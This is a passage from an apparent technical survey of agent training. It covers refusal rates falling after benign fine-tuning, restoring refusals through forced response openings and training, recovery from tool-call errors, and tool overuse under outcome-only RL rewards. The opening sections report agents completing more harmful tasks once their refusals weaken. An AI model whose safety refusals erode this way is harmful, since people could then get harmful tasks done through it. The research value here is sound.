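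Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but this alone doesn't show that refusals weakened, because a model that learns to operate websites will complete more tasks of every kind. Qwen2.5 refused more harmful web tasks after fine-tuning and still completed four times as many, which must reflect greater skill. Refusal rates are the better measure, and they fell in six of the eight comparisons. The two increases, both on web tasks, are small in absolute terms. The percentages imply a test of 63 tasks, on which GLM-4 went from two refusals to three and Qwen2.5 from two to eight.

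The clearest case is Llama on coding-agent tasks. Fine-tuning did not improve its success rate on harmless tasks, which stayed at 71.8%, but its refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 15.2% to 2.6%.

A larger study suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all trained on harmless data that didn't involve agents. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data usually had this effect, while mathematics and medical questions rarely did. With the lighter of two training methods, 200 steps on 1,600 examples from an instruction dataset raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 0.7%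 to between 34% and 59%, depending on the dataset.

Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe on each original model's internal activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two about as well as before in all 138 models. At the last token before the response, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. This suggests that the information that a request is harmful was still present in the models with weakened refusals, but had less influence at the point where the response starts. It isn't a complete explanation, because a probe can detect information in the activations but can't establish whether the model uses it.

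Hahm and colleagues also found that the way a response begins affects whether the agent refuses. All of the original Llama model's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Forcing the fine-tuned agent's responses to begin with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. An automatic search for better opening phrases avoided most of this loss. Across the models, these phrases raised refusals by an average of 68 points on web tasks and 45 points on code, and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points.

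Training can restore refusals as well. Hounie and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that refused none of a set of harmful chat requests and trained it on about 12,000 such requests paired with standard refusals. They required a high probability of refusing each harmful request and a low probability of refusing each ordinary one. The model then refused 99.8% of harmful requests in a held-out test. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's 45% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Limiting the average probability, rather than the probability for each request, produced 100% refusals and a win rate of 41%. The data contained no preference pairs. For an agent, the corresponding examples would be harmful tasks that the demonstrator refuses at the first step and similar harmless tasks that the demonstrator completes.

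## Recovering from errors

An agent recovers from an error when it notices that a step has failed, finds the cause and changes its plan. Suppose a customer has asked for a refund on order 4417 and `get_order` has returned a kettle at 39 euros, but the assistant swaps two digits in the next call:

```json
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 39}}
```

The assistant requests a refund for order 4471 instead of 4417. Order 4471 is another customer's order for a 25-euro toaster, so the tool returns the error "Amount exceeds order total". The message mentions the amount, but the mistake is in the order number. To recover, the assistant has to compare its call with the conversation, find the swapped digits and request the refund for 4417.

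Retrying the same call unchanged can make sense after a timeout, if the first call had no effect, but here it will fail every time. Lowering the amount to 25 euros is worse, because the call would then succeed and pay a stranger. Stopping is right when no call can work, for example because the order is older than the thirty-day limit. When the problem is two swapped digits, stopping abandons a task the assistant could finish.

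The usual measure is the recovery rate $r$, the share of tasks that a model solves among those in which at least one call failed. If $s_0$ is the share of all tasks it solves without any error, and $p_e$ is the share in which an error occurs, its overall success rate is

$$s_0 + p_e\,r.$$

Recovery rates aren't strictly comparable across models, because each rate covers only the errors that model makes. A model that learns to avoid errors that are easy to recover from can end up with a lower rate because the errors it still makes are harder.

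### Why clean demonstrations leave recovery out

Clean demonstrations never show an error message followed by a repair, which is another instance of the coverage problem. A common symptom is repetition. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that kept calling the same tool after an empty result in about 5–7% of cases, even when the software flagged the call as a repeat.

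To create the missing situations, the method takes recorded conversations in which the first call returned nothing, inserts two identical calls, and adds the software's rejection of the last one. The demonstration then either ends the conversation or continues as the teacher originally did.

The inserted calls stay in the context, but the SFT mask excludes them from the loss so that the model learns the repair without also learning to make the mistake. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same masking for agents that analyse satellite data.

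*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* measured the effect of masking the student's turns during training when an expert model finishes tasks that the student began. A 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. It solved 40.0% after training on the expert's turns alone, but only 31.8% when its own turns were also training targets. For a 7-billion-parameter student, masking made no difference.

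Keeping only successful trajectories doesn't remove bad habits, because an agent can read the same file twenty times and still fix the bug. All the trajectories in that study had passed the software's tests, but leaving the repetitive ones in the data lowered the larger model's score from 40.0% to 36.4%. The smaller model, tested on a different set of bugs, scored 11% instead of 17%, below the 13.3% it scored before this training.

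### How stored error examples go stale

If a developer collects failed calls only once, writes a repair for each and adds them to the SFT data, the collection may not match the errors the model goes on to make. Failures from another model may not resemble this model's, and training can make this model's own failures obsolete. Early on, the shop's assistant might fail mostly because it writes "39 euros" where the schema requires a number. Once it stops doing that, most of its remaining failures might involve wrong order numbers, which the collection barely covers.

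In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, a method for teaching models to correct their own answers in mathematics and programming. They found that SFT on recorded corrections made a model better at correcting the original model's first answers, but not the new answers it gave after training. SCoRe instead uses RL on pairs of successive answers from the current model and gives extra reward when the second answer improves on the first.

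SCoRe's models had no outside feedback, but models that use tools often receive error messages. Later work on tools has therefore concentrated on keeping the errors in the training data similar to those the model currently makes. The 2025 study of expert corrections acknowledges that the student's part of each trajectory becomes outdated during fine-tuning, and suggests collecting the data in several rounds.

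The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a cycle for an agent that operates phone apps. Annotators replay failed attempts, find the first important mistake and supply the correct action. They ignore later mistakes, because most of those follow from the first. A teacher model also scores each step as the student works. If the score stays low for several steps, the teacher takes over briefly, brings the task back on track and returns control. As the student stops making easy mistakes, the new data shift to harder ones.

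### Fission-GRPO

Fission-GRPO builds the renewal of errors into RL. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, introduced it in January 2026 for small models that tend to repeat invalid calls. They trained on 630 single decisions taken from longer conversations, each with a known correct call. Training proceeds in three stages:

1. The model makes several attempts at a decision, and an ordinary GRPO update follows. The reward combines format, closeness to the correct call and length.
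2. Software picks out every attempt that has invalid format or doesn't fully match the correct call. It adds an error message to each one. For format errors the message is a fixed one. For other errors, a 32-billion-parameter model writes a message in the style of a real tool.
3. The original conversation, the failed call and the message together form a new starting point. The current model makes a group of new attempts from there, and GRPO compares them with each other. The most recent failures come first, so the errors stay close to those the model still makes.

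The new starting point can help GRPO learn from hard decisions. Suppose the model finds the right call 2% of the time and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With eight attempts per group, only 15% of groups contain a success, and the rest provide no learning signal. If the error message raises the chance of success to 30%, 94% of groups contain both successes and failures.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by Qwen3-8B. τ-bench is the predecessor of τ²-bench, and the other methods are variants of GRPO.

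| Training | BFCL multi-turn | τ-bench, retail | τ²-bench, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75 | 35.7 | 29.8 |
| GRPO | 42.75 | 39.1 | 28.1 |
| DAPO | 43.12 | 45.2 | 34.2 |
| AWPO | 44.50 | 43.5 | 32.5 |
| Dr.GRPO | 44.88 | 47.0 | 39.5 |
| Fission-GRPO | 46.75 | 51.3 | 36.8 |

The advertised rise from 42.75% to 46.75% is measured against plain GRPO, which had already achieved most of the improvement over the untrained model. The method beats Dr.GRPO by 1.9 points on BFCL, or 15 of the 800 tests, but Dr.GRPO did better on τ²-bench's retail tasks.

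Extra training doesn't explain Fission-GRPO's gain over plain GRPO. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates, Fission-GRPO still led by 5.0 points in one setting and 2.4 in another.

The recovery rate on BFCL was an average of 5.7 points higher than with GRPO, and the share of tasks solved without any error was 1.75 points higher. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to recovery. If about 40% of tasks ran into an error, the two changes add up to 4 points by the formula above, and recovery would account for a little over half of the gain.

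Specific error messages improved the score more than the new attempts did. With one generic message for every failure, the score was 44.00%, 1.25 points above GRPO. Specific messages added another 2.75 points. The model that writes them can see the correct call. Its instructions forbid revealing the answer, but one of the paper's examples of an acceptable message is "parameter status expects value OPEN". Two annotators judged 96 of 100 messages free of leaks, but a message that reveals only part of the call can still help much more than "Amount exceeds order total".

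The main comparisons also lack an obvious supervised baseline. Each training decision has a known correct call, so a developer could use SFT with the failed call and error message in the context and the correct call as the target. Fission-GRPO's results therefore show that training on the model's current failures helps RL, but not that recovery requires RL.

### Supervised corrections of the model's own mistakes

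*MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on a 2.5-billion-parameter model for phones, tests several supervised ways of correcting a student model. All start from the same 12,180 attempts by the student, and none uses RL. The table shows accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn group.

| What the teacher supplies | Accuracy | Training tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 14.25% | – |
| Probabilities for each token the student wrote | 19.00% | 35.0 million |
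| One corrected turn at each state the student reached | 24.88% | 19.6 million |
| The rest of the task, from a state the student reached | 30.75% | 14.8 million |
| The rest of the task, keeping only verified successes | 16.50% | 3.9 million |

The student learned most when the teacher took over and finished the task. A single corrected turn shows the right next action, but not how to deal with what the tool returns afterwards. This method also used fewer training tokens than the two less intensive kinds of correction, so more training can't explain its better results. Repetition of failed actions reportedly fell from 74% to 8%, but the report is unclear about which of the other models had the 74% rate.

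More surprisingly, the last row shows that filtering by outcome removed most of the gain. Only 37.2% of the teacher's continuations passed the check, and *MobileLLM-R2* suggests that the filter discarded the most difficult recoveries. The filtered set was also much smaller, so separating the two effects would require a comparison at equal size. Even so, a teacher's action after an error can be worth imitating even if the task fails.

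This experiment has no group trained on complete, clean demonstrations from the same teacher, so some of the gain may have come from having more teacher data. Two studies of software agents include that comparison. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.9% of SWE-bench Verified after SFT on successful teacher demonstrations, and 27.3% when the teacher labelled states from trajectories that mixed student and teacher turns. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 23.4% and 29.8%. The 2025 study of expert corrections found a smaller difference for its 32-billion-parameter student, which scored 36.0% after training on 3,000 full expert demonstrations and 39.0% after training on 961 demonstrations and 961 corrections.

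GRPO barely improved on the untrained models in the DAgger study, with 11.6% for the smaller model and 8.2% for the larger one. This is weak evidence against RL, because GRPO used only 293 training tasks while the supervised methods drew on 2,338.

In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) trained an assistant for financial advisers on 4,200 SFT trajectories, about 5% of which demonstrated error recovery. In these, the assistant calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error listing the valid names, and picks the right one. The overall rate of tool-call errors was 55% before training, 38% after SFT, 15% after GRPO and 14% after DPO. Liu concludes that imitation is not enough.

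These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the recovery demonstrations, because Liu never trained a model without them. The demonstrations covered only invented tool names, whereas wrong argument values were the most common problem among the remaining failures. The error rate also counts mistakes but doesn't show whether the assistant repaired them. A fair test of supervised recovery would need demonstrations of repairing wrong arguments too.

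### Separating the reward from the source of the mistakes

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a model's own failures for both supervised and RL training. Their agent works in a terminal, where a faulty command can leave files in a bad state. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt many tasks and saved a snapshot of the machine after each failure. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from the snapshot. It could read the failed attempt but not the hidden tests, so it had to work out what had gone wrong.

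Xie and colleagues removed unsuccessful, malformed, rule-breaking and repetitive continuations, which left about 10,000 recovery trajectories. They used 6,000 for SFT, computing the loss only on the teacher's tokens, and used the tasks from the other 4,000 for RL. The supervised data were on-policy at the outset in the sense that the model about to be trained had made the mistakes, although its teacher wrote the repairs.

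The RL stage, ReTerm-GRPO, updates the set of failures as the model changes. Each update to the model combines eight groups of attempts at ordinary tasks with two groups that start from recent failures. The model makes its own repairs, and the reward depends on whether the task's tests pass at the end. The table gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
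| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.2% |
| After SFT on recovery trajectories | 25.8% |
| With standard GRPO | 28.0% |
| With ReTerm-GRPO | 34.8% |

SFT accounts for 5.6 of the 14.6 points gained. No SFT run used clean demonstrations of the same tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the 5.6 came from learning to recover.

Comparing the two kinds of RL is more useful. Both give the same reward for passing tests, but only ReTerm-GRPO starts some attempts from the model's own failures, and it scored 6.8 points higher than standard GRPO. Standard GRPO, which apparently also started from the SFT model, added only 2.2 points to SFT. The 6.8 points amount to only six tasks, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain, but they suggest that practice from failed states contributed more than training with the same reward on ordinary tasks.

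The DAgger study supports the same conclusion without any RL, since changing mainly the source of the states raised scores by 4.4 and 6.4 points. Together with *MobileLLM-R2*, this is good evidence that SFT can teach recovery when the data include the situations a model's mistakes lead to. Of the three verdicts, recovery therefore falls under behaviours that SFT can teach with on-policy labels.

The evidence that the mistakes must be the model's own is weaker, because most of these studies compare the model's own failures with clean demonstrations, not with another model's failures. Xie and colleagues argue that handwritten errors, as in the earlier system TermiGen, may differ from the ones agents make, but they didn't train the same model on both kinds. In the OpenAgent study, automatically generated error messages were enough to teach an SFT model to follow a redirection to another tool.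 Invented errors may therefore work well when a developer can predict what will go wrong, as with a tool that returns nothing, while a model's own failures are more useful for mistakes nobody anticipated.

RL still has practical advantages, because it routinely produces new failures and needs no teacher able to repair them. Even standard GRPO gives a model practice at recovery, since the model's attempts contain its own mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO from identical situations, which avoids the problem with ordinary recovery rates. In a programming task with several turns, the RL model chose the better next step in 46.8% of ordinary situations, but in 67.3% of situations where the researchers had just inserted an error. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the figures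 were 42.8% and 65.7%. The comparison is with the model before GRPO, so it doesn't show whether SFT on recoveries would have done as well.

RL also needs some successful recoveries to reward. *Bench2Robust* (2026) reports that an untrained model's attempts rarely contain enough of them. During training, it adds hints to the model's context about which repairs tend to work. *ReGRPO* (2026) has a teacher diagnose artificial near-misses, such as a call with one wrong argument, and uses RL to train the model to produce both the diagnosis and the corrected call. For a small model that almost never repairs a failed refund, a round of supervised corrections is a sensible way to start.

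### Noticing mistakes and avoiding them

In many of these methods, the model is told that something has gone wrong, so it practises finding the cause and changing its plan but gets less practice at noticing the problem. Fission-GRPO adds an error message after every failed attempt, including calls that a real tool might have accepted. ReTerm's recovery tasks begin with the statement that the previous attempt failed.

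Noticing and locating a mistake may be harder than repairing it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) built recovery data for agents that work across several computer applications, starting from trajectories with one planted error. The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, received hints that at first identified only the faulty step and became more detailed if it failed. With up to 24 attempts per task, it produced 6,724 of the 8,577 accepted repairs, and a teacher supplied the rest. The base model could evidently repair many errors once it knew where they were. Useful demonstrations for the shop would therefore include mistakes that cause no error message, such as a lookup that returns a toaster when the customer has complained about a kettle.

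Better recovery can also come with more mistakes. During GRPO on the programming task, Zhu and colleagues found that the reward for complete attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.10. The RL model's advantage shrank under a tight turn limit, and disappeared on some tasks, because the model had fewer turns to repair its errors. A reward for the final result is much the same whether the model repaired a mistake or never made one. That is reasonable for a failed lookup, but the assistant can't take back a refund to the wrong customer, so a developer should measure the accuracy of the first refund call separately, even if the assistant recovers well from errors.

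## Cost: whether a call is worth making

An assistant that recovers well from errors can still make calls it doesn't need. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant what voltage a kettle runs on. The assistant can answer from memory or pay for a web search, and both may give the same correct answer. The better choice depends on how much the search improves the assistant's chance of being right and on what the search costs.

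### The break-even rule

Let $p_0$ be the probability that the model succeeds without a call and $p_1$ the probability that it succeeds with one. Count a success as worth 1 and express the price $c$ of a call in the same unit. The call is worth making when

$$p_1 - p_0 > c.$$

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive the same rule with separate symbols for the value of a correct answer and the weight on the penalty for a call. If the assistant would get the voltage right with probability 0.80 without a search and 0.95 after one, the gain is 0.15. It should search if the penalty is 0.10 but not if it is 0.20. The rule also applies to each further call, so a second search has to add more than its own penalty.

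Both probabilities are specific to one model, so this is a self-relative property. The developer sets the price of a call, and a demonstration doesn't record it. A demonstration in which the assistant searches for the voltage is therefore consistent with any price below 0.15. A large set of demonstrations narrows the range, but only for someone who knows the gain from searching on each question. Even then, a student that copies the set perfectly learns when a search is worthwhile at only one price.

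Models that make equally few calls can therefore differ widely in how well they choose them. Take 100 questions, half with a gain of 0.5 from searching and half with no gain. A model that searches on a random 50 gets about 12.5 more answers correct, while a model that searches on the 50 with a gain gets 25 more. If the price of a search rises to 0.6, it exceeds the gain on every question, and neither model should search. Under the rule, a model should pick the calls with the largest gains and make fewer calls as the price rises, but a model with a fixed habit of calling rarely may do neither.

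*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) gives a clear example of such a habit. After RL without access to tools, a vision model made fewer harmful calls to a zoom tool, but mainly because it had almost stopped calling it. A small bonus for correct answers that used the tool increased calls both on questions the model failed without the tool and on those it could already solve.

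### Measuring tool overuse

The usual definition of tool overuse sets aside the price and asks only whether the model could have managed alone. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define the overuse rate as

$$\mathcal{O} = \alpha\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly without tools and $\beta$ is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. (The same two researchers led the ToolRL study.) The rate ignores repeated calls within a question. It can also never exceed $\alpha$, so a weak model gets a low overuse rate simply because it can do little by itself.

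Zeng and colleagues measured overuse of a Python interpreter in 16 models. They had each model attempt the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, eight times without the interpreter, and counted a problem as simple for that model if it answered correctly at least half the time. When given the interpreter, six models accessed through commercial APIs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, called it almost as often on simple problems (0.53 calls on average) as on the others (0.58).

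Access to the tool also lowered those models' accuracy on simple problems from 93.2% to 86.4%, which would make the gain from calling negative. This result is less reliable, because the 93.2% apparently comes from the same tool-free attempts that were used to select the simple problems, which would inflate it. The procedure also classed 959 of the 1,319 problems as difficult for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is hard to believe for school arithmetic and suggests a fault in the prompts or the answer checking.

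### A signal in the activations

A model that overuses tools may lack the information to decide whether a call is needed, or may have it and not act on it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built the When2Tool benchmark to distinguish these cases. Its 18 simulated environments cover calculations that may be too large to do without a tool, facts the model may not have learned, and procedures that may be too long to trace reliably. Each has three difficulty levels. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, and a hard one to give a fact about an invented person, which no model can have learned. The main experiments use the 15 environments that need at most one step of tool use, with 900 training tasks and 2,250 test tasks.

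By default, the models called tools often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues had each model answer every task without tools and labelled the task "tool necessary" if the model failed. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict this label from the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

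The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen necessary task above a randomly chosen unnecessary one, was between 0.89 and 0.96 across all six models. With only 90 labelled tasks, it still exceeded 0.81. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out that the probe is partly detecting surface features such as very long numbers. For Qwen3-4B, a second probe trained to separate easy tasks from hard ones gave lower accuracy when used to control calls at a similar call rate (82.2% compared with 84.8%), so labels from the model's own failures seem to help.

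To use the probe's score, the researchers wrote the first sentence of the model's response and let the model continue. If the score fell below a threshold, the response began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it began "I need to use a tool for this question." The table compares this method with instructions in the prompt, showing changes relative to a neutral prompt, averaged over the six models.

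| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) | Points lost per call saved, easy tasks | Points lost per call saved, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: tools are expensive, use sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| The same, with reasoning before the decision | −1.00 | −19.7 | 8.8 | 34.7 |
| Prompt: do not use tools | −0.71 | −28.7 | 25.2 | 60.4 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | −0.48 | −1.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

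The last two columns can be read as the number of correct answers lost for each call removed. On hard tasks, the instruction to use tools sparingly lost 0.315 correct answers per call removed, so following it there makes sense only if avoiding a call is worth more than that. The probe removed about as many calls overall, but on hard tasks it lost 0.034 correct answers per call removed. Models told that tools were expensive made fewer calls, but they gave up valuable calls along with worthless ones.

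The models behind this average differed widely. At this threshold, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 83.1% to about 88%. On the ordinary web-search questions in HotpotQA, the probe cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404 on 250 questions and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory led to only 367 searches, with accuracy at 26.0%, presumably because the model searched once or twice and then answered. Much of the probe's saving on HotpotQA came from ending repeated searches, which doesn't require knowing whether the first search was necessary.

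### SFT on targets built for the model

When2Tool also provides the most direct test of the remedy proposed in earlier sections for self-relative properties. Sun and colleagues built each model's SFT targets from its own results. If the model had solved a training task without tools, the target was that direct answer; otherwise, it was the model's own trajectory with tools. They trained all the weights for two passes, with the usual mask.

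SFT raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on all three models but didn't reliably reduce calls, which fell by 18% for Qwen3-1.7B and rose slightly for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. To check whether 900 examples were too few, they repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B with 6,000, using both full training and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
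| Before training | 89.2% | 0.941 |
| SFT, 900 examples | 91.3% | 0.951 |
| SFT, 6,000 examples | 90.0% | 0.998 |
| LoRA, 6,000 examples | 89.6% | 0.937 |
| Probe, threshold 0.1 | 91.1% | 0.985 |
| Probe, threshold 0.3 | 90.4% | 0.759 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 88.5% | 0.582 |

Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much a call costs. SFT on 900 examples gave the highest accuracy in the table. Compared with it, the probe at a threshold of 0.3 saves 0.19 calls per task but loses 0.9 points of accuracy, so SFT is better as long as a call costs less than about 0.05 of a correct answer. But SFT has no way to trade accuracy for fewer calls when calls become expensive, and adding examples didn't provide one.

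It is still odd that the model didn't learn to omit the calls its training targets omitted. One possible reason is that SFT weights all tokens equally, and the decision to call takes up only the first few tokens of a response that may run to hundreds, whereas the probe trains only on the decision. If so, giving the decision tokens more weight might help. The labels are also noisy, because each depends on whether the model succeeded without tools, which can be luck on borderline tasks. Sun and colleagues report only total calls for the SFT models, so the models may also have shifted calls from easy tasks to hard ones without changing the total.

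They caution that the results "do not rule out stronger objectives or alternative fine-tuning configurations". Two earlier works, SMART and a 2025 study by Hongshen Xu and colleagues, suggest that this caution is justified. As they describe the Xu study, fine-tuning a model to call tools only when its confidence was low roughly halved its calls on arithmetic and factual questions, although the tools simply returned the correct answer.

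### SMART, the supervised counter-example

Qian and colleagues built about 3,000 questions that mix steps a model should handle alone with steps that need a tool. The questions cover mathematics, facts that change over time, and requests that leave out the user's preferences. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which ones needed a tool, and wrote a justification for each choice. Qian and colleagues then trained five models on these demonstrations with ordinary SFT and compared them with the original models, which were prompted to choose when to use tools.

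Tool calls fell by an average of 24% across the three kinds of question, and performance improved by a relative 37% over the best baseline. Calls also fell on other tests. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B cut its calls per question from 2.53 to 0.76, while its accuracy stayed at 83%. On MINTQA, which tests recent and obscure facts, it cut them from 4.03 to 1.06 and answered 29.9% of questions correctly, up from 16.5%.

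So SFT can reduce tool use a lot, but it is less clear whether these models learned to judge when a call is worthwhile. The table gives the overuse rate $\mathcal{O}$ as a percentage.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH, before | MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 37.8 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.3 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 7.8 |

On MATH, a set of harder competition problems that supplied the mathematics training questions, Llama's calls fell from 1.93 to 0.88 per question, but its overuse rate hardly changed. It mostly stopped making repeated calls, but still made one on about as many problems it could have solved alone. On questions about changing facts, all five models ended up making almost exactly one search per question. That is the right number, but models that searched once out of habit would also reach it.

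This also reduces the apparent conflict with When2Tool. The models in SMART were older than Qwen3 and began with two to four calls on many questions, often repeating a failed query. Qwen3-4B in When2Tool began with 0.94 calls per task, close to the number SMART's models ended with. Demonstrations seem to work well for teaching a model not to repeat calls. Teaching it to skip the first call is harder, though SFT achieved some of this on GSM8K.

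The demonstrations were also not tailored to the student model. GPT-4o decided which steps needed a tool, using the source data as a guide, so a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model learned the same criteria for when to call one. This may have hurt Mistral-Small, whose accuracy on MATH fell from 76.0% when it chose its own calls to 69.8% after training, with half as many calls.

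### Outcome-only rewards leave out the price

RL alone doesn't solve the problem. An outcome-only reward sets $c$ to zero, so any call that raises the chance of success is worth making, even if the increase is only one in ten thousand. It also doesn't penalize calls that change nothing.

Zeng and colleagues tracked tool calls during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on demonstrations, then trained them with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 turns with tool calls per problem to 6.8. It was also much more accurate than the original Qwen model, so some of those calls were surely useful. To judge how many, they estimated the most calls the SFT model had needed to reach correct answers in 1,024 attempts. The DAPO-trained models consistently exceeded that number.

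The number of calls doesn't always increase. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vision model trained with an accuracy-only reward made about one call per question throughout training. An increase isn't always overuse, either. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), RL raised an arithmetic model's calls from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy rose too.

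In a cleaner example of overuse, *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B with a translation tool on tasks in 22 languages. With no penalty for calls, tool use on multiple-choice questions in major languages such as French and Chinese rose from zero to 77% of the two-call maximum per question, but the score was 82.3% both before and after training. Early in training, calls rose fastest in the languages where the model needed help, but this selectivity disappeared as it learned to translate nearly everything.

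### Putting a price in the training signal

The obvious correction is to charge for calls. In Zeng and colleagues' version, a wrong answer scores −1 and a correct one scores

$$1 - 0.05\,k,$$

where $k$ is the number of calls. The charge is small. If the assistant is right 80% of the time without a call, a single call pays for itself under this reward once it raises that to about 82%. They continued training the models that had already learned from the outcome-only reward. The table shows accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets. AIME is a difficult competition with 30 problems a year.

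| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, with the charge | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, outcome only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, with the charge | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Average calls fell by 66.7% for the smaller model and 60.7% for the larger one, while average accuracy changed by −1.1 and +0.9 points respectively. Such a small penalty removed most of the calls, which suggests that most of them had been adding very little. The 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell most, by 86%, on the easy GSM8K problems, which is consistent with the break-even rule.

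In the appendix, Zeng and colleagues describe runs with other group sizes and sampling temperatures as variations on the same reward, yet those models averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls, about as many as the outcome-only model's 5.1. Those runs may have left out the penalty on calls. If they included it, its effect is much less dependable than the main table suggests.

Preference pairs can carry the same information. Zeng and colleagues also sampled many attempts at GSM8K training problems, paired those with no calls or one call against those with many, and trained with DPO. This cut calls by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model that other researchers had trained with RL to use the interpreter, and by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. GSM8K made up nearly all of the test questions, so the 82.8% mostly reflects school arithmetic. On that set, ReTool-32B went from 2.5 calls per question to 0.5, and its accuracy rose from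 87.3% to 94.2%. On AIME 2025 it went only from 3.1 calls to 2.5. Qwen3-8B's accuracy improved on two of the three tests but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024. Zeng and colleagues didn't run plain SFT on the preferred attempts, so it isn't known how much the rejected ones contributed.

*OTC* (2025), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced a widely used alternative to a fixed charge. Its reward combines correctness with efficiency, and the standard for efficiency is the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question. It reports up to 68.3% fewer calls at comparable accuracy, and a rise of up to 215.4% in what it calls tool productivity:

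$$\text{TP} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{tool calls}}.$$

This ratio is a poor guide to whether calls are worth making. A model with 80 correct answers and 100 calls has a productivity of 0.8 correct answers per call, while one with 50 correct answers and 20 calls has 2.5. If each correct answer is worth 1 and each call deducts 0.10, the first model scores 70 and the second 48.

### When a penalty removes the calls a model needs

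The standard that *OTC* uses also changes during training. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that the fewest calls in a group depends on what the current policy samples. If a single attempt guesses the right answer by luck without making a call, the standard for that question becomes zero calls.

Jayarao and colleagues found that this can destroy useful behaviour. They first tried a penalty of the same general kind, which adjusts the reward of each correct attempt $i$ by comparing its calls with those of the other correct attempts:

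$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\,\tilde w_i.$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is positive for attempts with more calls than average and negative for attempts with fewer. In a language the model barely understands, it sometimes guesses correctly without translating, and the penalty then falls on the attempts that translated and so understood. The model then translates less, so more of its correct answers are guesses, which strengthens the penalty. Jayarao and colleagues call this the cascade problem.

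Their remedy applies the penalty only when at least $K$ attempts in the group have succeeded without the tool. Suppose a question has four options, the model makes eight attempts without translating, and $K$ is 6. If the model is guessing, at least one attempt is right 90% of the time, but six or more are right only 0.4% of the time. If it can handle the language and is right nine times in ten, the penalty applies in 96% of groups, so the system doesn't need labels for which languages are hard.

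The table compares the policies on three sets of tasks. "Low-resource" languages include Hausa, Quechua and Yoruba. Each cell gives the score, then tool use as a percentage of the two calls allowed.

| Training | Multiple choice, major languages | Multiple choice, low-resource | Mathematics, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 / 0 | 49.3 / 1 | 30.1 / 7 |
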